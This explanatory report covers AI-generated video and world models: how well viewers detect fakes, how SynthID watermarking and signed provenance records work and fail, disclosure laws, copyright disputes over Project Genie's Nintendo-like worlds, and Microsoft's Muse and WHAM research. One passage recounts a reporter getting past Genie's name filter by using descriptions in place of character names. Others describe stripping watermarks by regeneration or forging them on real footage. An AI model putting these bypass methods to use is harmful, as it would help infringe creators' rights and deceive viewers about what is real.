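All of this matters more because viewers often fail to spot generated footage. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 short silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, participants judged 62.5% correctly, or about 11 of the 18 clips, compared with the 9 expected from guessing.

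In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 clips to 87 people and got a similar average of 60%. They also distinguished three ways of making a video. One of these, outpainting, takes real footage and generates what lies beyond the edges of the frame, which resembles what Genie does with a Street View image. Viewers recognised outpainted clips as generated 49% of the time, and only 32% of the time when the scenes were historical. This suggests that viewers may have similar difficulty with the black-and-white Stockyards, although the 32% figure is based on only two clips.

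Viewers caught 79% of the clips generated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from text alone. Sarfraz and colleagues used a different generator for each method, so this difference doesn't show that a real starting picture makes a fake easier to catch. The text clips came from Veo 3, probably the strongest of the three generators.

They also report that viewers tended to label clips as AI, but the averages they give don't support this. Viewers labelled 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the generated ones as AI, or roughly 47% overall. Among the real clips, viewers did badly only on natural scenery, mistaking about half of it for AI. Xue and colleagues found almost no tendency in either direction.

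The best result comes from a laboratory study, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026). Shi, Jiang and colleagues gave Veo 3.1 the first frame of a real video and a description, much as Genie gets a real starting view. Forty people then judged 78.4% of the real and generated clips correctly. But they knew that some were fake, and they watched each five-second clip twice, which people scrolling through a feed seldom do. On the second viewing, their eyes moved to places where something might be wrong, such as a glass whose water level stayed the same while juice poured into it. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), people watched one set of clips for their content and another to find the fakes, and their viewing behaviour changed once they knew that a video could be fake.

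None of these experiments used clips from Genie. In May, Google's Diego Rivas said that the Street View worlds looked more like a video game than a photograph, so viewers might well have recognized more of them as generated. Parker-Holder said interactive worlds were six to twelve months behind ordinary video in accuracy. If that still holds, Genie 4 has roughly caught up with the 2025 generators that fooled people in these tests.

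People's confidence doesn't reliably indicate who will be fooled. On average, participants in Xue and colleagues' study were about as certain as they were accurate, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by almost 13 percentile points. Those who were more certain than their answers justified were also more willing to share the clips, though the study can't show that their certainty was the cause. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident too, so a short course in spotting fakes could backfire if it raises confidence more than skill.

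### How the watermark gets in and out

All video and audio from Genie 4 contains SynthID, a hidden watermark that software can recognise later. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains the version for pictures, which Google also applies to video frames.

It consists of two neural networks that learn together. An encoder takes a finished picture and alters its pixels by amounts too small to see. A decoder examines a picture and estimates whether the alteration is there. During training, software damages the pictures on their way from one network to the other by cropping, rotating, compressing or brightening them. The two networks, f and g, learn to minimise

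E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ]  subject to  d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

x is a picture, τ is a random edit, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". E is the average over many pictures and edits. The condition on the right limits the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture to a small amount ε. The decoder should recognise marked pictures after an edit without flagging unmarked ones, and people should see no change. A larger ε would make the mark more likely to survive edits but also easier to see.

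The encoder is applied to finished pictures, so it works with any generator. Gowal and colleagues aim for less than 10% extra time. For Genie, that limit would be about 4 of the 42 milliseconds available per frame. With video, the system can mark one frame while it generates the next.

The decoder gives each picture a score, and the operator sets the minimum score that counts as a detection. Gowal and colleagues set this threshold so that one unmarked picture in a thousand would trigger a false alarm. They then put 10,000 photographs through 30 common edits. The decoder found 99.98% of the marks on average, and 98.06% after the harshest combinations of edits. The best competing system averaged about 91%.

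As with checks on Genie's frames, rare false alarms add up on a large platform. If only 1,000 pictures in a million are marked, about half of the detections will be wrong. The operator can raise the threshold, or set two thresholds and have the system give no verdict on scores between them.

The mark can also carry a 136-bit message, for example to identify the model that made the picture. This message is more fragile than the mark itself. After the same edits, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, all 136 bits would be right only 57% of the time. In practice, errors are probably concentrated in a few badly damaged pictures, and developers can add redundancy. Still, some edits will destroy the information about which model made a picture while leaving enough of the mark to show that AI made it.

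These tests used still photographs. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that a video's watermark also has to survive recompression, clipping, changes of speed and whatever a platform does to uploads. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites research in which even basic edits weakened SynthID's signal, and an attack that removes the hidden pattern by redrawing the picture with another generator. An attacker could also try to forge the mark on a genuine video, so that a real fire at the pharmacy looks fake. Gowal and colleagues make each mark depend on the picture that carries it, so that it is harder to copy to another picture.

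### Signed records, and what a second recording destroys

C2PA, an industry coalition, takes another approach, called Content Credentials. The software or camera that makes a file attaches a digital fingerprint of the content and a list of statements about the file's origin and later edits, then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature. If someone changes the content without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

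SynthID marks the whole Toledo clip as AI-made, including the shop front that really exists. A signed record could also show that the clip began with a Street View image from a certain month and that the user added smoke. Starling Lab found no C2PA record on Genie's output in February, and Google's documentation for Genie 4 mentions only SynthID.

The record is vulnerable because it is attached to the file rather than embedded in the picture. Gowal and colleagues note that people can easily remove it and that software often removes it by accident.

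| What happens to the clip | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| A website strips the metadata | Stays | Lost |
| Someone records the screen with software | Probably stays, despite recompression | Lost |
| Someone films the monitor with a phone | Uncertain | Lost, and the phone may add its own |
| Someone makes the clip with a tool that uses neither | Never there | Never there |

Filming a monitor adds glare, a slanted angle and interference patterns all at once, and the 30 edits in the SynthID test don't reproduce that combination. Filming can also replace a signed record with a misleading one. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign photographs when they are taken, and TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026) reported in May that video would follow. If a phone that signs video filmed the burning pharmacy on a screen, the signature would correctly certify that a camera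 took the footage.

The last row of the table shows the largest gap. Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, reports that Google has put its SynthID watermark into more than 100 billion images and videos. OpenAI, Kakao, ElevenLabs and Nvidia have also adopted it, and Quartz (2026) describes how people can check a file in Google Search or Chrome. Finding a watermark is therefore informative, but its absence proves little, because a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add one, including world models that run on people's own machines.

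### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generators of images, sound or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect, as reliably as is technically feasible. Systems already on the market when the rule took effect had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that Parliament and the member states agreed in May after the European Commission had proposed February 2027. Genie 4 did not qualify for the extension because it reached subscribers on 18 November. Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

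Those who use such systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines broadly enough to include convincing false images of existing places and events. The burning pharmacy is a deepfake even if nobody appears in it. The duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist who posts the clip for fun doesn't have to label it, though a news site that publishes it does. For evidently artistic or fictional works, a discreet notice is enough.

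California lawmakers postponed the state's AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label, and embed a hidden disclosure that names the provider, the system and the time of creation. Google's Gemini easily passes the user threshold, but Project Genie may not on its own. If it doesn't, whether the Act covers it depends on how a court reads the definition. The Act exempts video games and interactive experiences only where users don't generate the content, so the exemption wouldn't help Google here.

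Neither law requires a provider to say which parts of a clip come from a photograph. Starting 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms, including social networks, to show users the data a file carries about its origin, and will prohibit them from knowingly removing it. Camera makers have until 2028 to offer signed capture.

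## Copies of Nintendo's games made with Project Genie

Jay Peters, a reporter for The Verge, got access to Project Genie shortly before it opened to subscribers on 29 January 2026. Peters used short prompts to make worlds that resembled three Nintendo games: Super Mario 64, Metroid Prime and The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild. The worlds made Peters laugh, but they were poor games. They had no scores or goals, the controls lagged so badly that the worlds were almost unplayable, and a second copy of the hero, Link, briefly appeared in the Zelda world. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs* reprints the report.

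### What Google blocked, and when

Peters also tried to recreate Kingdom Hearts, a series in which Disney characters appear alongside heroes from Japanese role-playing games. Project Genie rejected a prompt that named Donald, Goofy, Jack Skellington and Cloud Strife. When Peters replaced the names with descriptions, the tool generated a preview in which all four were easy to recognise, as was Sora, the hero of the series. But it blocked Peters from entering the world.

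A filter that checked only for names would have allowed the second attempt, so Google seems to check something else before a run, perhaps the preview picture or the meaning of the description.

Nintendo's games had less protection. The tool stopped making worlds based on Super Mario 64 only shortly before Peters published, citing the "interests of third-party content providers". Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) speculated that Nintendo's lawyers had already contacted Google, but offered no evidence. Kotaku took the block as a sign that Google knew the copies were illegal, though a company may also block something as a precaution while the law is unclear.

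When Peters asked why the tool accepted Nintendo's characters, Google's Diego Rivas replied that it was a research prototype "designed to follow prompts a user provides" and that Google was monitoring its use. His reply doesn't explain why Disney's characters were better protected. Google may have put them on a blocklist earlier.

Other subscribers soon posted clips in the style of Grand Theft Auto and Harry Potter, according to Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'*. ScreenHub's *Google's Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reported that copyright holders were having some clips removed, but didn't say which clips or which companies, so it is unknown whether Nintendo had any taken down. Cawley (2026), in *Legend Of Zelda*, described one Zelda imitation still circulating on 3 February. ScreenHub also wrote that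 the tool appeared to have no specific guardrails against copying, but the Kingdom Hearts refusals contradict this.

### The paraglider nobody asked for

In Breath of the Wild, Link can leap off a cliff and open a paraglider. The Link in Peters' world did this too, although Peters hadn't asked for it and was surprised.

In Nintendo's game, a rule in the code opens the paraglider when the player presses a button in mid-air. Genie has no such rule. Peters suspects that it learned from many videos of players jumping and then gliding. If so, once the picture shows a figure like Link in the air, a frame with a paraglider is one of the most likely to come next. The model needed video to learn what Link does after a jump, though still pictures would have been enough to teach it what he looks like.

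Genie can copy only the parts of a game's behaviour that appear on screen. In Breath of the Wild, gliding uses up stamina, shown by a green ring, and Link falls when it runs out. Genie may draw the ring because it appears in the videos, but it has no stored stamina value to count down.

All this comes from a single test, and the explanation is Peters' guess. Researchers could check it by putting a knight, a schoolgirl and a Link look-alike in the same landscape, making each one jump fifty times and counting how often a paraglider appears. If only the look-alike glides, the model has tied the behaviour to the character, but if all three do, it has probably tied it to the scenery.

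Google has said little about the training data. Rivas told Peters that Genie 3 was "trained primarily on publicly available data from the web". That phrase covers anything people can watch, even if the owner hasn't agreed to its use. Nintendo Life wrote that Google had trained the model on YouTube videos, mostly without permission, but Rivas didn't mention YouTube in that statement.

Google has defended such training in another case, in which independent musicians accuse it of using songs they uploaded to YouTube to train its music generator, Lyria 3. Ferra.ru's *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ* (2026) reports that Google responded that the musicians can't prove it and that YouTube's terms would allow it anyway. The argument about YouTube's terms would be weaker for gameplay videos, because a player who uploads a recording of Breath of the Wild cannot give Google rights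 that belong to Nintendo.

### Training, output and responsibility

If Nintendo sued over Genie's training, it could argue that copying its games into the training data was illegal even if the model never generated Link. Dunning and Bepko's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) explains that the central issue in such American cases is whether training on unlicensed works is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. An appeal about an AI tool for legal research was still pending in mid-2026, according to Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026).

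Some plaintiffs focus on how a company obtained its videos. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* describes a claim that TikTok's owner scraped millions of YouTube videos and bypassed some of the site's technical protections. Runway, which makes the interactive system GWM Worlds 2, faces a similar suit, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. This argument would be difficult to use against Google, which owns YouTube and does not need to bypass its protections.

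After Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued two AI companies, Midjourney and MiniMax, Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) noted that Hollywood studios focus more on what the generators produce. An owner doesn't need access to the training data to show that an output resembles its character.

In the MiniMax case, the judge accepted that copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character separately from the film it appears in. The studios alleged that MiniMax's generator, Hailuo, added costumes, accessories and other details that the prompts hadn't mentioned, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The paraglider is a detail of the same kind, which makes it harder for Google to say that the tool only follows users' prompts.

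Whether the user or the operator is responsible depends partly on the type of claim. Direct infringement means making the copy oneself, and contributory infringement means helping or encouraging someone else to make it. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' contributory liability in a case between Cox and Sony. OpenAI then successfully used the decision in its defence, and Midjourney made the same argument in July, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). The studios reply in Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* that companies that intentionally promote infringement remain liable.

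MiniMax, for example, advertised Hailuo with the studios' characters and sponsored tutorials on how to generate them, according to *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The contributory claim against it survived in May, two months after the Supreme Court's decision. Google would be harder to accuse of such promotion, at least judging by the two ready-made worlds Peters tried, a rolling ball and a backyard racetrack. A claim of direct infringement would not depend on advertising.

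A copyright owner can also sue the user of an AI generator. Alcon, a producer of the film Blade Runner 2049, refused to let Tesla use images from the film at an event, and alleges that Tesla and Elon Musk then used an AI generator to make a similar image. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026) reports that the judge let the copyright claim proceed.

| Case | Federal court | What the owners object to | Last known step |
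|---|---|---|---|
| Disney v. Midjourney | Central District of California | Training and output of an image generator | Order on training data, 29 September 2026 |
| Disney v. MiniMax | Central District of California | Training and output of an image and video generator | Judge refused to dismiss, 22 May 2026 |
| Alcon v. Tesla | Central District of California | Use of one generated image | Judge refused to dismiss, reported February 2026 |
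| YouTube creators v. ByteDance | California | Scraping videos for training | Judge refused to dismiss, 2026 |
| YouTube users v. Runway | New York | Scraping videos for training | Judge refused to dismiss, 2026 |

The four refusals to dismiss let the cases continue but don't establish that anyone broke the law. Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and five versions of its image model. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney's motion on contributory infringement was still undecided in mid-October. A similar disclosure order against Google would show how much Zelda footage it used to train Genie.

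None of these cases concerns an interactive world, and no suit that does is publicly known.

### Whether it matters that the copy is playable

A generated world, unlike a clip, changes with what the player does, but this difference alone would probably not protect Google from a copyright claim. In *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982), a US appeals court held that copyright covers a game's pictures and sounds even though each player produces a different sequence of them.

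Copied behaviour is a harder problem because copyright doesn't protect the rules of a game. Nintendo could hardly claim gliding after a jump, but it would have a better case over the particular way Link looks and moves. Sony raised a similar issue in 2025 when it sued the Chinese company Tencent over a game without generated worlds. TechNode's *Sony sues Tencent over alleged plagiarism* (2025) reports that Sony accused Tencent of copying how the mechanical creatures in Sony's Horizon games move and interact with their surroundings. The companies settled confidentially, according to MBHB's *Gaming Industry IP News* (2026), so the court never decided how much such similarities count towards infringement.

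Evidence of copying is also harder to collect from a playable world. The studios' lawyers could produce examples from Hailuo by typing prompts, but in a Genie world the player has to jump before the paraglider appears, and it may not appear in the next run. Nintendo's lawyers would have to play each world many times and record what they did.

Judges deciding fair use also consider whether the copy harms the market for the original. A playable imitation could compete with a game more directly than a clip does, but Peters' minute-long worlds are no substitute for Breath of the Wild. Nintendo would therefore have a stronger argument about lost licence fees than about lost sales.

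### What a list of names can stop

404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* explains that the simplest filter refuses prompts that contain certain words. It causes almost no delay, works on prompts entered during play as well as opening ones, and stops people who just type the name of the game they want. When a rights holder complains, the operator can add a name to the filter within minutes.

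Filtering prompts for characters' names is a weak safeguard because a picture of Link infringes Nintendo's rights even if nobody typed "Link". 404 Media found that OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, still produced content from Nintendo's games after OpenAI tightened its filters.

Descriptions are harder to judge because many of them fit both a protected character and an original one. "A boy in a tunic with a sword and shield" could be Link or a hero from many folk tales. Genie might draw Link in one run and an original character in the next, so the operator has to inspect the picture and decide how much similarity is too much, which courts find difficult even with months to consider it.

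Comparing pictures also produces more false matches as the list of characters grows. Suppose software compares each preview with 10,000 protected characters and wrongly finds a match once in a million comparisons. If the errors are independent, it will reject about 1% of original previews (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Doubling the list would roughly double that share. Even a perfect check of the preview would miss the paraglider, which appears only after the jump.

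Blocking a list of names also causes wrongful refusals, because Mario is a common first name and "link", "cloud" and "goofy" are ordinary words. A filter that only matches names would refuse "a goofy dog under a pink cloud", though a language model given the whole sentence should allow it. Even the language model may refuse lawful requests, such as one for the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse, whose American copyright expired in 2024, or one from a Nintendo designer who wants to try out an idea.

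### Owners, licences and fans

Besides protecting sales, a company that has spent decades on a character has good reason to want a say in what the character does. Sora 2 users, for example, made videos of Pikachu shoplifting and SpongeBob at a Nazi rally. According to Mishcon de Reya, Disney and Universal asked Midjourney to adopt technical measures against copying before they sued it. The studios say Midjourney released newer versions instead.

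Small developers are in a weaker position because they can't afford a case like Disney's. 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever* describes how AI was used to clone one developer's game idea and how companies flood online shops with imitations to confuse buyers.

Licensing would let owners earn money and set conditions. OpenAI at first allowed copyrighted characters in Sora 2 unless the owner objected, then began to require permission. Disney later agreed to license characters to OpenAI. The agreement as announced also covers costumes, props, vehicles and environments, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. A generated world needs all of these, and a licence for Zelda would presumably also have to cover the paraglider and how Link uses it. But the developer of a model trained on thousands of games would need thousands of contracts, and AI companies are likely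 to negotiate first with the owners who can afford to sue.

Fans have made unofficial versions of Nintendo's games for years, and Nintendo has often shut them down. Techdirt's *Enjoy This Fan Made Take On 'Mario 64' While You Can* (2022) mentions remakes of games that are decades old and a version of Super Mario Bros. for 75 players. Those projects took skill and a lot of work. Project Genie lets people who can't program or draw make something similar that lasts a minute. If nobody else sees the result, it is hard to see who is harmed.

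This defence works better for the fan than for Google, which was charging $124.99 a month for a three-month AI Ultra package when the tool launched, according to Creative Bloq. Nintendo could treat the two differently by letting subscribers play such worlds privately, provided that Google paid it a fee and blocked downloads of the video. Some subscribers would still record their screens, but Google would no longer be supplying the copies.

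## Microsoft's Muse and the use of world models in game studios

A studio that trains a world model on its own game avoids the copyright dispute over Project Genie's Nintendo imitations. Microsoft's researchers trained Muse on recordings of Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four combat game by Ninja Theory, a studio Microsoft owns. They wanted to help developers try out ideas early in a project. The researchers call the model WHAM, short for World and Human Action Model, and Microsoft now uses the name Muse for a family of such models.

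### What game developers wanted

Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues first interviewed 27 people from eight studios for *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Nature, 2025). In 90-minute video calls, groups of three or four coworkers tried a mock-up that seemed to change a game level when they typed, drew on the picture or supplied an example image. The researchers had scripted the results so that participants could discuss what they wanted from such a tool without being limited by existing models.

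Participants had already used AI to find ideas, but the results often didn't fit their games. A new idea had to fit the game's physics, visual style and story. Participants also wanted to make many small changes and have the tool keep them. One executive said of designers that "we just know something's off and we tweak". Text prompts work poorly for this because designers often can't say what is wrong until they have fixed it.

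The researchers recruited studios through a Microsoft programme for start-ups and chose ones that used AI tools or planned to. Developers who don't want such tools were therefore unlikely to take part.

### How Muse learned one game

Ninja Theory recorded 60,986 matches between September 2020 and October 2022, which gave the researchers about 500,000 individual sessions and more than seven years of play. Each recording contains the video and the matching controller inputs, so Muse, unlike the first Genie, didn't have to infer actions from the video.

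An encoder turns each frame of 300 by 180 pixels into 540 tokens, whole numbers that each stand for one of 16,384 learned visual patterns. Another 16 tokens describe the buttons and sticks. A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters receives frames and actions in alternation and predicts the next token, much as a language model predicts the next word:

p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋ₖ, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is an image or controller token, and k is at most 5,560, which is enough for ten frames with their actions, or one second of play.

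Some of the tokens are controller inputs, so Muse predicts both what a human player would press and what would appear on the screen. This makes it a world model and a policy in one network. It can keep playing without outside input, or a developer can replace the predicted inputs and have Muse generate the frames that follow.

The researchers also built a prototype, the WHAM Demonstrator, based on the wishes expressed in the interviews. A developer picks a starting frame and gets several possible continuations. They can go back to any frame, paint in an extra opponent or change the controller input, and generate again from there.

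### Consistency, diversity and persistency

Kanervisto and colleagues turned the interviews into three tests. Consistency means that generated play stays coherent and follows the game's rules, so that nobody walks through a wall. To measure it, they took 1,024 recordings that Muse had not seen in training. Muse received the first second of each recording and all the player's inputs, and generated ten seconds of play. The researchers then compared the generated videos with the real ones by a standard measure, the Fréchet Video Distance:

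FVD = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

A separate neural network converts each video into a list of numbers. μ is the average of these lists, and Σ is a matrix describing how the numbers vary together. The subscript r marks the real videos and g the generated ones. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A distance of zero means the two groups have the same μ and Σ.

Larger versions of Muse generally did better, and the largest could produce coherent two-minute sequences. But the measure compares groups of videos, not each video with its original. Suppose a door is open in half the real videos and locked in the other half. If Muse produced the same split but put the open doors in the wrong videos, the score could still be excellent. Better scores generally went with better human ratings, but the researchers checked this on only three generated sequences at three stages of training.

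Diversity means that one starting point can lead to different continuations. To measure it, the researchers compared Muse's predicted controller inputs with those of human players using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that would turn one collection of inputs into the other. Random inputs scored 5.3, while Muse ended well below 1, close to the distance between two samples of human play.

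This test pools all the inputs regardless of when they occurred. A model that jumped as often as people do, but always in the wrong place, would pass. The test also gives higher scores to models that play like existing players, while the developers interviewed were looking for ideas they hadn't had yet.

Persistency means that a user's change remains in the generated gameplay. To test this, two researchers edited a power cell, a character or a jump pad into frames from the game, in plausible but new locations. Muse then generated one second of video with the controller idle, and other team members judged whether the object was still recognisable.

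| Object added by hand | Kept after one edited frame | Kept after five edited frames |
|---|---|---|
| Power cell | 58% | 86% |
| Character | 45% | 85% |
| Jump pad | 58% | 98% |

The judges didn't know how many edited frames Muse had received, and pairs of judges agreed on 270 of 300 videos. The 98% figure is based on 40 videos, so it corresponds to one failure. Ten edited frames did not work significantly better than five. Small objects and those that blended into the background were more likely to vanish.

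All three objects were already common in Bleeding Edge. If a designer paints in a creature that the game has never contained, keeping it in the scene is much harder, and one second is a short time to keep it there. The researchers did not test whether developers who used Muse had better ideas or finished sooner, and they state that they were not offering a tool ready for use in a studio.

### A level of Quake II without the game

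The original Muse produced about one image a second, far too slow to play. About six weeks after its release, Microsoft put a faster model online that imitates part of Quake II, a shooter from 1997. Microsoft Research's *WHAMM! Real-time world modelling of interactive environments* explains the gain in speed. A large network drafts all 576 tokens of an image at once, instead of predicting them one by one. A smaller network then repeatedly hides some of the tokens and predicts them again. The new model produces at least ten images a second, at roughly twice the original width and height.

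The model needed only a week of recorded play because professional game testers systematically covered one part of one level. Visitors could walk, jump, shoot, blow up barrels and find some of the level's hidden areas.

Players could make an enemy disappear by looking at the floor, because the model receives only the last nine frames, or 0.9 seconds. Looking at the sky could move them to another part of the map. Enemies were often blurred, shots did the wrong amount of damage, and the health number was unreliable. The picture froze at the lift that ends the level because the testers had stopped recording there. The controls lagged once many people were using the demonstration.

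The game designer and writer Austin Walker spent most of a recorded session stuck in a dark room, according to Tech Edition (2025). A dark frame probably has the same effect as a frame full of sky.

### Faster play from a day of recordings

Microsoft later renamed this real-time version WHAM-RT. In November 2026, Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models*, reported a version for Bleeding Edge that runs at 17 frames a second on a single H100 processor. They measured a 79-fold gain over the original Muse. (With Microsoft's earlier figure of one image a second, it would be about 17-fold.)

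Making the model faster lowered the quality of its output somewhat. Six experts compared 180 pairs of 11-second clips without knowing which model had made them. They preferred the slow original in 80 cases and the fast version in 36, and saw no difference in 64. Stevenson and colleagues stress that the fast version was at least as good in 55.6% of the comparisons, but by the same measure the original was at least as good in 80%.

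The more interesting result for small studios is that a version trained on 28 hours of play did better on long runs than one trained on a year of play. Over 900 frames, or a minute and a half, its Fréchet distance (lower is better) was 298.5, compared with 488.5 for the version trained on a year of play and 243.7 for the original Muse. Training took 14 hours on 128 processors, about an eighth of the computation used for the full version.

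A studio with one day of recordings shouldn't expect the same result. The researchers selected their 28 hours by searching a much larger collection for places that players seldom visit. They also reused an image encoder trained on Bleeding Edge's full data. They tested all the models on the one character in the curated recordings, which may have favoured the specialised version. A random 28 hours scored 297.7, so careful selection mattered less than one might expect, at least by this measure.

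Muse also needs recorded play, which a studio can collect only after it has built something playable. Faster processors won't remove this limitation, so Muse is better suited to a sequel, or to a new character in an existing game, than to a game that is still an idea.

### What Marble hands over

World Labs, a company led by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, sells Marble, a tool that doesn't require a finished game. Marble turns text, photographs, a video or a rough arrangement of boxes and walls into a 3D scene, which the user can edit, enlarge and join to other scenes before exporting it (World Labs, *Marble*, 2025).

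Marble can export a scene in several formats. Gaussian splats are clouds of semitransparent particles that look most like the original scene. Radiance Fields' *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model* reports two million particles at full resolution and 500,000 in a lighter version for real-time use. A detailed mesh represents the scene as triangles, the usual form in games. A collision mesh is a much coarser set of surfaces that a game engine uses to determine where a character should stop. Developers can load the scenes into Unity and Unreal, the two best-known commercial engines.

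*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) distinguishes renderers, which produce pictures for people to view, from simulators, which produce a description that software can compute with. It classes Genie 3 as a renderer. It also warns that generated geometry can look right while surfaces cut through each other or the scale is wrong. A doorway might look normal but be too narrow for the player's character. A developer can measure and widen the doorway in an exported scene, but not in Muse's output, which contains no geometry.

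World Labs released a successor model, Atlas, on 12 November 2026. The company says Atlas turns splats into meshes for games and works with the 3D program Blender. So World Labs still supplies material for conventional game development while building models that generate worlds in real time.

### A key, a door and a score

Suppose a designer wants a small level in which the player finds a key in a cellar, earns 100 points for it, and uses it twenty seconds later to open a door upstairs.

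In a game engine, the designer needs to store three facts: whether the player has the key, whether the door is open, and the score. A few lines of code connect them. Touching the key sets "has key" to true, removes the key from the cellar and adds 100 points. Pushing the door opens it only if "has key" is true.

Muse could learn what all this looks like from recordings of people playing the level. But its memory holds only one second of play, so by the time the player reaches the door, it no longer has the frames that showed the player picking up the key. The door may open for a player who never went to the cellar, and a player who took the key may find it there again on returning.

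An icon of the key in a corner of the screen would help, because the model could copy it from frame to frame and the picture would serve as memory. The on-screen score works the same way, but the model can make copying errors. As a hypothetical example, if the model misdraws a digit once in 1,000 frames on average and then copies the mistake, the chance of a wrong score after twenty seconds at ten frames a second is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

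Marble can generate a cellar with stairs and a door-shaped surface, but not the game's rules. A developer has to separate the door from the wall, make it swing and write the code for those rules.

| Part of the level | Muse | Marble | What a developer must still code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls and stairs | Redrawn in every frame | Stored as 3D shapes | Nothing for Muse; character movement for Marble |
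| Key | Remembered for a second, or while an icon is visible | A shape, if the scene includes one | Picking it up, and removing it from the cellar |
| Door | May open or stay shut by habit | A shape that doesn't move | The lock, the hinge and the check for the key |
| Score | Digits in a picture | None | The number and the rule that adds 100 |

An obvious remedy is to combine the two approaches. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests pairing generated pictures with selected facts that software stores and updates. It shows why this is necessary with an example much like the key: a model that produces a plausible reward is wrong if the player has already collected it. Someone must still decide which facts to store. If a designer stores the key and the score but forgets the door, the door may be locked again after the player has gone through it.

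### The fall in game shares

Shares in game companies fell on 30 January 2026, the day after Google opened Project Genie to subscribers. Kachwala (2026), in *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model*, reported for Reuters that in afternoon trading Take-Two, the publisher of Grand Theft Auto, was down 10%, Roblox more than 12% and Unity 21%.

Unity sells a game engine, so its larger fall suggests that investors expected world models to replace engines. The product that alarmed them could only generate worlds that lasted 60 seconds, and it couldn't keep score. Sherwood News (2026) reported that video game experts did not think it would destroy the industry. It described the fall as part of a wider pattern in which each new AI product sets off losses in the market it affects.

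The level with the key supports the experts for now, because a studio needs an engine to run the lock whether an artist or Marble made the cellar. Cheaper scenery could even bring Unity more customers. The longer-term risk is that a company will combine a world model with its own store of facts and rules and sell the package to people who would otherwise have learned to use an engine. Share prices show how seriously investors took that possibility on one afternoon, but they are not evidence of what studios did.

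Studios got easier access to such tools on 21 January, when World Labs opened Marble to other companies' software, according to the company's *Research & Insights*. World Labs released Atlas ten months later. Studios can use both to generate material during development and correct it before anyone plays the game.

### Testing a game that is different every time

Whether a world is generated before release or during play matters most for testing. If a studio uses Marble to generate the cellar before release, testers can explore all of it, and customers get the same cellar. If a model generates the cellar while the customer plays, testers can check only samples of what the model might produce.

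If testers play 3,000 sessions and find no serious fault, the studio can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about one in 1,000, provided the sessions are independent and typical of how customers play. A million customer sessions could still produce up to 1,000 serious faults. Customers will also try things that testers didn't think of, such as staring at the floor for an evening to see what appears.

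Software agents could play far more test sessions than people can. *GameWAM* (2026) presents a model that, like Muse, predicts both the game and the player's actions. In Minecraft, the model searched for objects, chased animals and recovered from a mistake in a menu. But *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* points out that a studio also needs an independently checked account of what should happen. To test a locked door, for example, it needs a written rule that the door stays shut without the key, and software that can tell from the picture whether the rule held. Writing all the rules in this form is already much of the work of programming the game.

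Faults are also hard to reproduce in a generated world, because repeating a tester's steps may lead to a different result. *WorldFoundry* (2026), a software framework for running many world models, records the controls, pictures and settings of each run. If a studio also kept the exact model version and random numbers used in each run, support staff could in principle replay the session in which a customer's key disappeared.

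Fixing errors is the larger problem. In an engine, a programmer can correct the rule for the lock without changing the rest of the game. Retraining a model to fix the lock may also change how enemies move or how stairs look, so the studio has to test everything again. Keeping the lock in code avoids this, which is another reason to use a world model for little more than the pictures.

### What an age rating would cover

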